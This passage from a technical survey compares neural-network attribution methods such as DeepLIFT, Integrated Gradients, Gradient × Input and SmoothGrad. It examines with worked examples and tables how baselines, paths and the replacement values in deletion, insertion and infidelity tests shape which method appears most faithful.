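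| Method | Mean error, first convolutional layer | Mean error, second convolutional layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, both rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Gradient × difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |

Rescale did only slightly better than a single gradient multiplied by the difference from the baseline, and Integrated Gradients did slightly worse. Only RevealCancel did clearly better, so on this network the benefit came from handling cancellation rather than from averaging slopes. The researchers warn against generalising from the single gradient's good result, since saturation can still make it fail elsewhere. The test somewhat favours all four methods because it resets neurons to the same baseline the methods use.

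### Rescale as a gradient with average slopes

A derivative in a deep network is a sum over all the routes from a feature to the output. Each route contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes f′(z) of the nonlinear functions along it. Ancona and colleagues proved that Rescale computes the same sum with one substitution, replacing each slope f′(z) with

g(z) = [f(z) − f(z′)] / (z − z′)

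This is the function's average slope between its input z′ on the baseline and its input z on the actual example. The two calculations give the same result because linear layers contribute the same weights to both, g(z) is the Rescale multiplier, and the two chain rules have the same form. Programmers can therefore implement Rescale by replacing the derivative of each nonlinear function with g(z) and multiplying the resulting gradient by the displacement.

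Integrated Gradients averages the product of slopes along the line, while Rescale averages each slope separately and then multiplies. The two methods agree exactly if every route passes through only one nonlinear function, as in the saturated network, the threshold and min(a, b). In these cases, z moves evenly from z′ to its final value on the straight line from baseline to input, so the average of f′ is g(z). In deeper networks, the methods generally differ because averaging a product of slopes usually gives a different result from multiplying their averages.

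In practice, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients often give similar attributions. Ancona and colleagues found that the two correlated very highly on several image classifiers and a simple text classifier, and described DeepLIFT as a good, faster approximation of Integrated Gradients. So if both beat the raw gradient in a test, their success is closer to one piece of evidence for the first view than to two.

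### When the baseline methods reduce to Gradient × Input

In a ReLU network without biases, and with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients, Rescale and Gradient × Input are identical. Multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the input to every ReLU by α and changes no signs. The same ReLUs stay active, so the gradient is the same at every point of the line except the baseline itself. The average gradient is then the gradient at the input:

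IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂f(αx)/∂xᵢ dα = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Every activation on the baseline is zero, so Rescale's g(z) is max(0, z)/z. This equals 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, the same as the ordinary derivative.

Ancona and colleagues established the link for Rescale through layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that passes the output back in proportion to each neuron's share of the next neuron's input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved a more general form of the link for Integrated Gradients, showing that if f(αx) = αᵏf(x) for all positive α and some k ≥ 1, Integrated Gradients equals Gradient × Input divided by k.

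For f = max(0, 2a − b) and the input (3, 1), Gradient × Input, Rescale and Integrated Gradients all give (6, −1), which adds up to the output of 5. Adding a bias of −4 inside the ReLU lowers the output to 1, but Gradient × Input is still (6, −1). The ReLU is now active only for the last fifth of the line from the zero baseline to the input, so Rescale and Integrated Gradients both give (1.2, −0.2). With a single ReLU, these two methods scale every Gradient × Input attribution by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Rankings can differ when a network has several ReLUs with different average slopes.

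Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers with and without biases. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct label was among the network's five best guesses, and the average relative difference between Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients:

| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
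| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small remaining differences come from approximating the integral. Averaging changes the attributions a lot on ordinary networks, but the size of the change doesn't show which version is more faithful.

The first view does not apply to networks without biases, because their output grows in proportion to α and so cannot level off between zero and the input. If Integrated Gradients still scores higher than the raw gradient on such a network, the whole advantage must come from multiplying by the displacement rather than from averaging.

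### Two networks, one function, different attributions

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, because it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. Their example is this pair:

F(a, b) = max(0, max(0, a) − 1 − max(0, b))

G(a, b) = max(0, max(0, a − 1) − max(0, b))

The expressions inside the outer ReLUs differ only when a is below 1, and then both networks output 0. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of zero, both networks output 1, but Rescale gives them different attributions. In F, the outer ReLU's input changes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1/2 and the attributions are (1.5, −0.5). In G, the ReLU on a − 1 has an average slope of 2/3 and the outer ReLU has a slope of 1, so the attributions are (2, −1). Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

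Sundararajan and colleagues say this happens because the chain rule fails for finite differences. The rule does hold for a chain of one-input functions, because the ratios cancel. It fails when a neuron combines several inputs, because the start and end values don't determine how the inputs interacted along the way. RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks here, but it is not invariant in general either.

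They worry that attributions could depend on which of the two networks training happens to produce. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje concede that DeepLIFT may not always be preferable for this reason. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) adds that DeepLIFT does not guarantee symmetry between features, because its multipliers depend on the weights and routes that connect each feature to the output.

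Deletion and insertion scores depend only on a network's outputs, so F and G give identical curves for any given ranking of the features. If DeepLIFT ranked the features differently in two such networks, one ranking would score better on both. The scores therefore can't support the argument that each ranking could be faithful to its own network, even though Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the process inside the model, and F and G use different processes.

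### Products, gates and attention

Rescale has no rule for multiplying two signals. If the software uses the ordinary derivative at that step, completeness fails. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with max(0, x₁ − 1) × max(0, x₂). With an input of (3, 2) and a baseline of zero, both factors rise from 0 to 2, and the output rises from 0 to 4. The derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor, 2, so each feature receives 2 × 2 = 4 and the attributions add up to 8. Integrated Gradients gives 8/3 and 4/3, which add up to 4.

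An early version of DeepLIFT, described in *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), restores completeness by setting each factor's multiplier to the average of the other factor's baseline and actual values. In the example, both multipliers are 1 and each feature receives 2, but the division still differs from that of Integrated Gradients.

Products are common in networks that process language. An LSTM, which reads a text word by word, multiplies its signals by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from the text. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT diverged from Integrated Gradients on an LSTM that classified film reviews, and they advise against using the plain Rescale version on such networks. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper left open how to apply the method to recurrent networks, which include LSTMs.

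Transformers, the networks behind current language models, rely on attention, which has the same difficulty in both of its multiplications. Attention first multiplies vectors called queries and keys to score how relevant each word is to another. A softmax turns these scores into weights, which are then multiplied by a third set of vectors, the values. The softmax is another problem because each of its outputs depends on many inputs, and Rescale only covers functions of one input.

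Researchers have developed rules for these steps mainly within LRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes how AttnLRP, a 2024 version for transformers, gives each factor half the credit for a product. The 2016 DeepLIFT rule gives the same split if both factors are zero on the baseline. CP-LRP, another version of LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, so no credit flows back through the queries and keys.

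AttnLRP's softmax rule does not preserve the total. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) defends this by arguing that a softmax has non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the credit belongs to something like a bias. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses the need for a new rule for every new type of layer by defining LRP rules for elementary operations, which cover any layer built from them.

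### What software computes under the name DeepLIFT

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) reports that Captum, a widely used library, offers DeepLIFT's Rescale rule but not RevealCancel, while the original DeepLIFT package and the paper's own innsight package offer both. Captum modifies the backward pass one layer at a time, which makes RevealCancel hard to add because that rule depends on which inputs to the preceding linear layer raised the neuron's value and which lowered it.

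The SHAP library runs an extended DeepLIFT against many background examples and averages the results, so the attributions add up to the output minus the average output on those examples, rather than minus the output on one baseline. According to a comment in a copy of SHAP's source code, Ancona and colleagues inspired the gradient-based implementation, which does not use RevealCancel. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) extends Rescale to chains of different models, such as a neural network that feeds a decision tree, if the method used at each stage satisfies completeness.

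Libraries also differ in how they handle max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. The largest value may be in a different place for the baseline than for the input, and the 2017 paper left open how best to handle this. Koenen and Wright compared the libraries on 1,600 small untrained networks. For Rescale, most results matched to within 0.000001 in absolute terms, with occasional differences of up to 0.001. Results for the version averaged over many baselines differed more between SHAP and innsight, mainly because the two handle max pooling differently. Two studies that report DeepLIFT scores can therefore have tested different calculations.

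## The case that the tests favour methods with a baseline

On the second view, baseline-referenced methods score higher because removal tests measure almost the same quantity that these methods estimate. When a tester deletes feature i, its value moves from xᵢ to the replacement value rᵢ and the other features stay where they are. The output then falls by

(xᵢ − rᵢ) × (the average slope of f in feature i during the move)

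Like the deletion test, Integrated Gradients multiplies the change in a feature by an average slope. If the baseline equals the replacement values, the change is the same in both, and only the slopes differ, because the deletion test moves one feature at a time and Integrated Gradients moves them all together. The test ends with every feature at its replacement value, so the individual drops in output add up to f(x) − f(x′), the same total that Integrated Gradients divides among the features. The raw gradient gives only the slope at the input and leaves out the size of the change.

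### Two changes at once

Integrated Gradients changes the raw gradient in two independent ways. It multiplies by the displacement from the baseline, which on its own turns ∂f/∂xᵢ into (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, or Gradient × Input if the baseline is zero. It also replaces the gradient at the input with the mean gradient along the path. The Captum library's implementation multiplies by default, but users can turn this off to get only the averaged gradient.

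In the function f = 6 × min(x₁, 1) + x₂ + 2x₃, the first feature is saturated at the input (2, 5, 1), because its effect stops growing at 1. Setting each feature to its baseline of zero lowers the output by 6, 5 and 2 respectively, so the best ranking is x₁, x₂, x₃.

| Method | Displacement | Averaging | Attributions | Output during deletion | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | No | No | (0, 1, 2) | 13, 11, 6, 0 | 7.83 |
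| Gradient × Input | Yes | No | (0, 5, 2) | 13, 8, 6, 0 | 6.83 |
| Averaged gradient | No | Yes | (3, 1, 2) | 13, 7, 5, 0 | 6.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | (6, 5, 2) | 13, 7, 2, 0 | 5.17 |

Both changes help here, though their shares of the gain would differ with other numbers. Testing only the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients gives the total gain of 2.67 but doesn't show how much of it came from each change.

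Many comparisons have this design, including the 2016 test by Sundararajan and colleagues and a much more recent one in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026). Møller and colleagues scored nine attribution methods, including a new one of their own, on 1,000 photographs and four image classifiers. They subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, replacing deleted pixels with zeros and starting insertion from a blurred image. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.374 and saliency 0.294, but they did not test Gradient × Input, so the gap of 0.08 could come from either change. Studies that follow Simonyan and colleagues in taking absolute values introduce a third difference, because a pixel that counts strongly against the class then ranks near the top, and deleting it raises the output.

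Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their experiments because of those absolute values. Every method they compared includes the displacement, so their results are evidence about averaging but not about the gap between raw gradients and the other methods.

### Local and global attribution

In the investment example from Ancona and colleagues, where capital is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, the displacement alone reverses the ranking. The raw gradient puts the second investment first, but the first contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. (The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000, but only $10,000 is consistent with its own total.)

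A deletion test that sets each investment to zero agrees with the contributions. If the test instead takes one dollar out of each investment, it agrees with the gradient:

| Test | Removed first | Capital during deletion ($) | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw everything | First investment | 115,000; 10,000; 0 | 33,750 |
| Withdraw everything | Second investment | 115,000; 105,000; 0 | 81,250 |
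| Withdraw one dollar | First investment | 115,000; 114,998.95; 114,988.95 | 114,996.71 |
| Withdraw one dollar | Second investment | 115,000; 114,990; 114,988.95 | 114,992.24 |

When the test withdraws everything, a random ranking averages 57,500, so the raw gradient does worse than chance. The gradient is still correct, because it gives the exact return on one more dollar.

Ancona and colleagues think local attributions like the gradient are suited to finding how to change an input to get a desired output, as when building adversarial examples, inputs with tiny alterations that make a classifier fail. They think global attributions are suited to finding how a feature's presence affected the output. They say the two tasks converge when the model is linear, but this seems inconsistent with the investment model, where the rankings are opposite even though the model is linear. Averaging the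 gradient has no effect in a linear model because the slope is the same everywhere. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline therefore equals Gradient × Input, and it differs from the raw gradient only because it multiplies by the displacement.

### Choosing the winner by choosing the replacement

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that for linear models, f(x) = w·x + b, the choice of what replaces a removed feature determines which attribution methods get the best deletion score. They considered two ways of removing a feature.

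In the first, the tester sets removed features to zero. Deleting feature i lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ at that point on the curve and at every later one. With d features, the first deletion lowers d points, the second lowers d − 1, and the last lowers one. By the rearrangement inequality, the area is therefore smallest when the tester deletes features in descending order of wᵢxᵢ, which is what Gradient × Input computes. In a linear model, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same ranking, as do occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero, and RISE, the random masking method of Petsiuk and colleagues.

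In the second, the tester adds random noise to each removed feature, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The noise averages ½, so the expected change in the output is ½wᵢ, and the best order depends only on the weights, not on the features' values. Picard and colleagues conclude that the best methods here are the raw gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the raw gradient over noisy copies of the input. Both methods return w in a linear model.

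The second proof has a sign error. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so deleting the features with the highest weights first gives the worst deletion score instead of the best. The conclusion holds if the tester subtracts the noise. Whether the noise is added or subtracted, the weights alone determine the ideal ranking, and multiplying them by the feature values can only make it worse. Picard and colleagues show that the same methods are optimal for insertion in each case, with the same caveat about the sign of the noise.

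The zero result also depends on the method's baseline matching the values the test uses to replace features. In a linear model, Integrated Gradients with baseline x′ ranks features by wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), while a ranking by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where rᵢ is the replacement value, scores best on the test. If x′ differs from r, Integrated Gradients is no longer guaranteed the best score and can score lower than the raw gradient.

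### The same reversal in trained networks

Linear models are a special case, but Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, found the same reversal in neural networks. One of their networks, with three hidden layers, predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 health, economic and demographic measures. For 100 test cases, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. A good ranking puts unimportant features at the bottom, so a smaller change is better.

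When the features were set to zero, the best group included Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and occlusion. When Gaussian noise was added instead, raw gradients and SmoothGrad did best. The pattern was consistent when the highest-ranked features were altered, and on other models and a dataset of home-equity credit applications.

This is some of the best evidence for the second view, because Gradient × Input falls in the same group as Integrated Gradients even though it does no averaging. The groups differ in whether the methods include the displacement. But the networks were small and used tabular data, and saturation may matter more in a large image classifier.

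Han and colleagues explain the pattern by treating each method as a linear approximation to the network, fitted over a particular set of altered inputs. For the raw gradient, these are tiny random shifts around the actual input. For Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, they are copies of the input scaled by a number between 0 and 1. DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation don't fit this scheme. For the methods that do, Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem: however well a linear explanation fits one set of altered inputs, its worst error on some other set is at least as large as that of the best single linear model for the whole input space. That error is large for a strongly nonlinear network, so an explanation can be called best only for a specified set of altered inputs.

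### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, had already warned that the choice of replacement input has a significant effect on faithfulness scores. Picard and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet50, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They replaced removed pixels in eleven ways:

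- **One colour:** zero, a random colour, the average colour of the dataset, the average colour of the image, or the median colour of the dataset.
- **Noise:** values drawn from a uniform or a normal distribution.
- **Shuffling:** pixels swapped across the whole image or within a small area.
- **Frequencies:** scrambled magnitudes or phases of the waves that make up the image.

The deletion score ranked the attribution methods so differently between schemes that Picard and colleagues call it unreliable for comparing methods. The ranking was just as unstable on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

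These changes fit the second view, but they don't test the theorem about noise. The theorem concerns adding noise to a pixel's value, whereas the experiments replace the value with noise. In a linear model, replacing a pixel's value with normal noise centred on zero has the same average effect as setting it to zero, so it should favour Gradient × Input over the raw gradient. A general change in the ranking of 15 methods also can't show that displacement is the cause.

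Møller and colleagues found less change in a smaller check on the ConvNeXt network. Integrated Gradients scored 0.191 with zeros, 0.160 with blur and 0.138 with noise, but its rank relative to RISE and their own method stayed the same. The check didn't include raw gradients, so it could not have shown the reversal that Han and colleagues found.

Insertion rankings were much steadier on ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues argue that this steadiness is misleading. They measured how unnatural an altered image is by the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest ordinary image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far from normal by this measure. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, so it favours methods that restore something recognisable in the fewest steps. Those methods would tend to do well whatever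 the replacement was. Deletion starts from the real photograph and gets most of its score while the image is still fairly normal. Insertion rankings were also less steady on the vision transformer.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more consistent measure, which they called symmetric relevance gain. Picard and colleagues tested it with ten replacement schemes and twelve attribution methods and found that the rankings still changed with the scheme. They suspect that the measure looked stable in the original study because none of the schemes there removed much information.

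It is unclear whether a better replacement could settle the matter. Picard and colleagues want one that removes information without making the image unnatural, but the eleven schemes trade one goal against the other. Several schemes also aren't neutral, since ResNet50 often predicted a class with high confidence when given an image made up only of replacement pixels.

Filling the gap with a realistic reconstruction has a different fault, because it can restore the evidence the test removed. In a well-known example, a classifier tells wolves from huskies by whether there is snow in the background. If the test removes the snow, a model that fills in missing parts of images will paint it back.

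They propose computing a replacement image for each network, chosen so that the activations entering its last layer are all zero. This gave a better trade-off than the standard schemes. It doesn't address the second view, though, because the test still moves each pixel from its actual value to a fixed value, which gives an advantage to attribution methods that multiply by the size of that move.

### Infidelity

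Deletion scores use only the ranking. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that uses the numbers themselves, and it shows even more directly how the choice of alteration picks the winner. Let I be a change subtracted from the input, and let Φ be an explanation that gives one slope per feature. The explanation predicts that the output will fall by I·Φ, the sum of each feature's change times its slope. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

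INFD(Φ) = E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The average runs over whatever changes the tester chooses, and lower is better.

Suppose the tester uses only one change, I = x − x′, which takes the whole input to the baseline. Let Φ be the gradient averaged along the straight line from x′ to x. Multiplying each component of Φ by the displacement gives the Integrated Gradients attribution, so

I·Φ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)Φᵢ = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

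Completeness makes the predicted change equal f(x) − f(x′). The actual change, f(x) − f(x − I), is the same quantity, so the error is zero. Φ has to be the averaged gradient without the displacement, because the formula already multiplies by the displacement and using the finished attributions would count it twice.

Now suppose one feature changes by a small amount ε. The prediction is exact if εΦᵢ = f(x) − f(x − εeᵢ), where eᵢ is a step of one unit in feature i. Dividing by ε and letting ε go to zero gives Φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, so the best explanation is the raw gradient.

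The one-ReLU network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows both cases. At x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the raw gradient is 0 and the averaged gradient is ½:

| Change I | Actual fall in output | Error of raw gradient | Error of averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | (0 − 1)² = 1 | (1 − 1)² = 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | (0 − 0)² = 0 | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |

A method can score perfectly on the single change to the baseline even if it divides the total change in output wrongly among the features. Take f = 2x₁ + 5x₂ + x₃ with the input (4, 1, 3) and a zero baseline. The slopes (4, 0, 0) correctly predict a fall of 16, although they ignore two of the three features. Any attributions that satisfy completeness also pass, including those of DeepLIFT. Testing how the total is divided requires changing different groups of features, as Ancona and colleagues do in their Sensitivity-n test.

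Yeh and colleagues say that local and global explanations should be compared separately, and in their experiments they multiply either every method's attributions by the displacement or none of them. When they multiplied all of them and removed random squares of pixels, Integrated Gradients beat the gradient on handwritten digits (1.88 against 2.38, where lower is better) but not on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs (16.03 against 15.99).

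Later researchers sometimes choose small changes. *FRInGe* (2026), which introduces a new variant of Integrated Gradients, measures infidelity with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of only 0.02. With changes this small, the measure is close to the one for which the raw gradient is ideal. A path method that scores well has therefore done so on a test that favours the gradient, and one that scores badly may still estimate contributions well.

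### When contribution is the right question

Defenders of baseline-referenced methods can accept nearly all of this and still deny that the tests are biased. If a user wants to know what a feature contributed, a test that removes the feature measures the right thing, and the raw gradient scores lower because it measures something else. Ancona and colleagues write that the effect of a feature's presence is "usually desirable from an explanation method". Someone asking why the investor ended up with $115,000 wants to know about the $105,000, even if that investment had a poor return.

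That seems right for many uses of attribution, including the sheep photograph, where the user wants to know which pixels led the network to the label "cow". It also separates this complaint from cases where a test really does treat methods unequally. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that removal tests can penalise a method because its scores cause a different amount of information to be lost, which is not part of the question the test is meant to answer. The paper corrects for the expected loss.

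The reply justifies preferring Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT to the raw gradient for estimating contributions, but it doesn't show that the gradient is unfaithful. Han and colleagues propose that an explanation of a linear network should recover the network's weights, a standard the raw gradient meets. It returns w, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They note that Integrated Gradients would pass without this multiplication, so they object to multiplying by the displacement, not to averaging the gradients.

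The reply also doesn't show that averaging gradients helps. Gradient × Input estimates contributions too, and in a linear model it does so exactly. If Gradient × Input scored as well as Integrated Gradients on a given network, the test would still be fair, but the result wouldn't support the claim that averaging had corrected the gradient.

Finally, a contribution is always relative to some alternative, and the reply leaves that alternative unspecified. When a study uses black both as the baseline and as the replacement value, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, because the pixel matches the baseline. The deletion test can't expose this as a mistake, because replacing black with black changes nothing. If the network recognised an animal by its black fur, a test with grey replacement pixels could reveal the omission.

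## The case against a general advantage: baselines, paths and impossibility results

On the third view, a baseline is an assumption about what a missing feature looks like, and depending on its quality, that assumption can hurt an attribution as much as help it. Methods that use a baseline may then do better than the raw gradient on one network or question and worse on another, so neither family is better in general.

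### The blind spot at the baseline value

A feature that equals its baseline value, like black fur on a black baseline, gets an attribution of zero from both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, whatever the network does with it. Take a model with two pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁) + x₂

The output rises as the first pixel gets darker and the second gets brighter. For the input (0, 0.5), it is 1.5.

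| Method | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, white baseline (1, 1) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0 |
| Raw gradient | −1 | 1 |

The black baseline gives the first pixel zero attribution because the pixel has the same value in the baseline image. The white baseline reverses the ranking. Completeness gives no reason to prefer either baseline, since the model outputs 1 for both and both sets of attributions add up to 0.5.

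Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, also found that Integrated Gradients did not highlight pixels of the baseline colour in photographs, whatever colour they chose, even where those pixels made up the main object. With a black baseline, for example, it did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale.

Sturmfels and colleagues also give a medical example, in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous and a patient has a level of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0. They acknowledge that this follows from the purpose of a baseline, because a missing feature should get no credit. But a blood sugar level of 0 is a measurement and a black pixel is part of the picture, so neither is really missing.

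### Other ways to represent a missing pixel

Sturmfels and colleagues considered four other baselines for images, and each has its own weakness:

- **The most distant image** moves every pixel as far from its actual value as the range allows. It has no blind spot, but it carries a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents missing information.
- **A blurred copy** removes detail in a way that people find natural. Pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change, however, so the map favours edges and fine texture.
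- **Uniform random noise** treats no colour specially, but some random pixels land close to the actual values and create blind spots in arbitrary places.
- **Gaussian noise around the actual image** has the same problem, and the user must also choose how much noise to add.

Sturmfels and colleagues then compared baselines by removing the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs. Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training data did better than most. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that it benefited from resembling the test. When they instead removed a box around each map's centre of mass, all the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than a random map. They did not name a best baseline.

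### Shifting the input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, changed the encoding of images without changing what the network computed. Their first network read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0, and adjusted the biases in the first layer to compensate. If m is the shift, w a neuron's weights and b its original bias, then

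w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The two networks had the same weights and gave the same output for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attributions should match too, a requirement they call input invariance.

Raw gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed the test. Gradient × Input failed because it multiplies by pixel values that had changed. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also failed, since zero represented black in the first network's inputs and white in the second's. It passed when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, but failed when the researchers shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number. They could also compute a shift that made the map for a digit show a hand-drawn cat.

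Integrated Gradients fails these tests only because the baseline does not move with the data. If the user also adds m to the baseline, every displacement and the gradients along the path stay the same. In the checkerboard test, the adjusted baseline would be the checkerboard itself, which represents a black image in the second network's input. Affine scale invariance, one of the axioms that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use, includes this adjustment. The experiment shows the risk of defining a baseline by a number such as zero without checking what that number means in the data.

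Raw gradients change when an input is rescaled, though not when it is shifted. If a model receives height in centimetres instead of metres, and its weights change to match, the slope for height becomes a hundred times smaller. Height may then fall in the ranking although the model makes the same predictions. Integrated Gradients is unaffected if the user converts the baseline too, because the difference between the input and the baseline becomes a hundred times larger, offsetting the smaller slope.

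### Noise collected along the path

The path is a further assumption. On a straight line from black, all the pixels brighten together, and the network may react to a half-lit image in ways that have little to do with the real one. A contrived example shows how this can corrupt the attributions:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₃ + 12x₃(1 − x₃)(x₁ − x₂)

Let the baseline be (0, 0, 0) and the input (1, 1, 1). The second term disappears when x₃ is 0 or 1, so x₁ and x₂ can affect the output only while x₃ is in between. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the slope in x₁ is 12α(1 − α), which averages 2. The slope in x₂ averages −2, and the slope in x₃ is always 1.

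Integrated Gradients therefore gives (2, −2, 1). These attributions add up to the correct total of 1 because the errors on x₁ and x₂ cancel. The raw gradient at the input is (0, 0, 1). Replacing deleted features with zero gives a deletion score of 0.17 for the raw gradient and 0.5 for Integrated Gradients (lower is better), so averaging over the path makes the ranking worse in this example.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* addresses this with a path that depends on the network. At each step, the method moves only the features with the smallest partial derivatives, so the features with the most influence at that point move later. In the example, the output's slope with respect to x₁ and x₂ is 0 while x₃ is 0, so they move first and receive no attribution. Then x₃ moves with a slope of 1, and the attributions are (0, 0, 1). In a photograph of a flower pot, the method's attributions were less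 noisy outside the pot than those from the straight-line path.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, attribute the noise to fine texture. Networks are very sensitive to it, and the straight-line path introduces it at the same rate as an object's overall shape. The paper's method uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between input and baseline into components ordered by size. It adds the largest components first, and these usually hold the image's broad structure.

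Kim and colleagues compared paths using DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better. They tested three image collections on three networks, with a black baseline for all three methods. Guided Integrated Gradients beat the straight path in six of the nine combinations, and Spectral Integrated Gradients beat it in all nine. The advantage may be specific to images, because in a small trial on text the spectral method came close to ordinary Integrated Gradients only when its path was nearly straight. They also point out that no theorem guarantees the faithfulness of either the spectral path or the straight one.

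### How far the baseline moves the score

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with three baselines on ResNet18, using 500 images from ImageNet:

| Method | Black (zero) | Average colour | Blurred copy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

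Replacing the black baseline with a blurred one nearly doubles the score of plain Integrated Gradients. The spread of 0.147 is also larger than the gap of 0.08 that Møller and colleagues found between Integrated Gradients and saliency, though they used other networks. The ranking changes too, with Guided Integrated Gradients scoring well above the plain version with a black baseline and slightly below it with a blurred one.

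A blurred baseline may score well partly because insertion tests often start from a blurred image too. *FRInGe* tested ten existing methods by blurring the removed pixels, and Blur Integrated Gradients had the best insertion and deletion scores. Its path runs from a blurred image to the sharp one, and the paper suggests that this similarity to the test is a likely reason for its scores.

The same experiments include a more direct challenge to the idea that baseline-referenced methods are better. SmoothGrad has no baseline, yet it beat Integrated Gradients on both scores:

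| Network | Method | Insertion score (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Integrated Gradients | 0.415 | 0.178 |
| ResNet-18 | SmoothGrad | 0.477 | 0.122 |
| Inception-v3 | Integrated Gradients | 0.647 | 0.271 |
| Inception-v3 | SmoothGrad | 0.690 | 0.206 |

SmoothGrad can outscore Integrated Gradients without comparing the input with a baseline. This isn't evidence that the raw gradient would do as well, because SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy inputs.

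### Averaging, weighting and replacing baselines

Expected Gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Each sample consists of a randomly drawn baseline x′ and a random position α on the line from x′ to the input. The attributions add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baselines. A black pixel now gets zero attribution only from baselines that are also black at that pixel, as in the third row of the two-pixel table above.

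The method needs more samples than Integrated Gradients to converge, and *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) adds that it often assigns too much importance to irrelevant background. Sturmfels and colleagues observe that the user must still choose a distribution of baselines instead of a single baseline.

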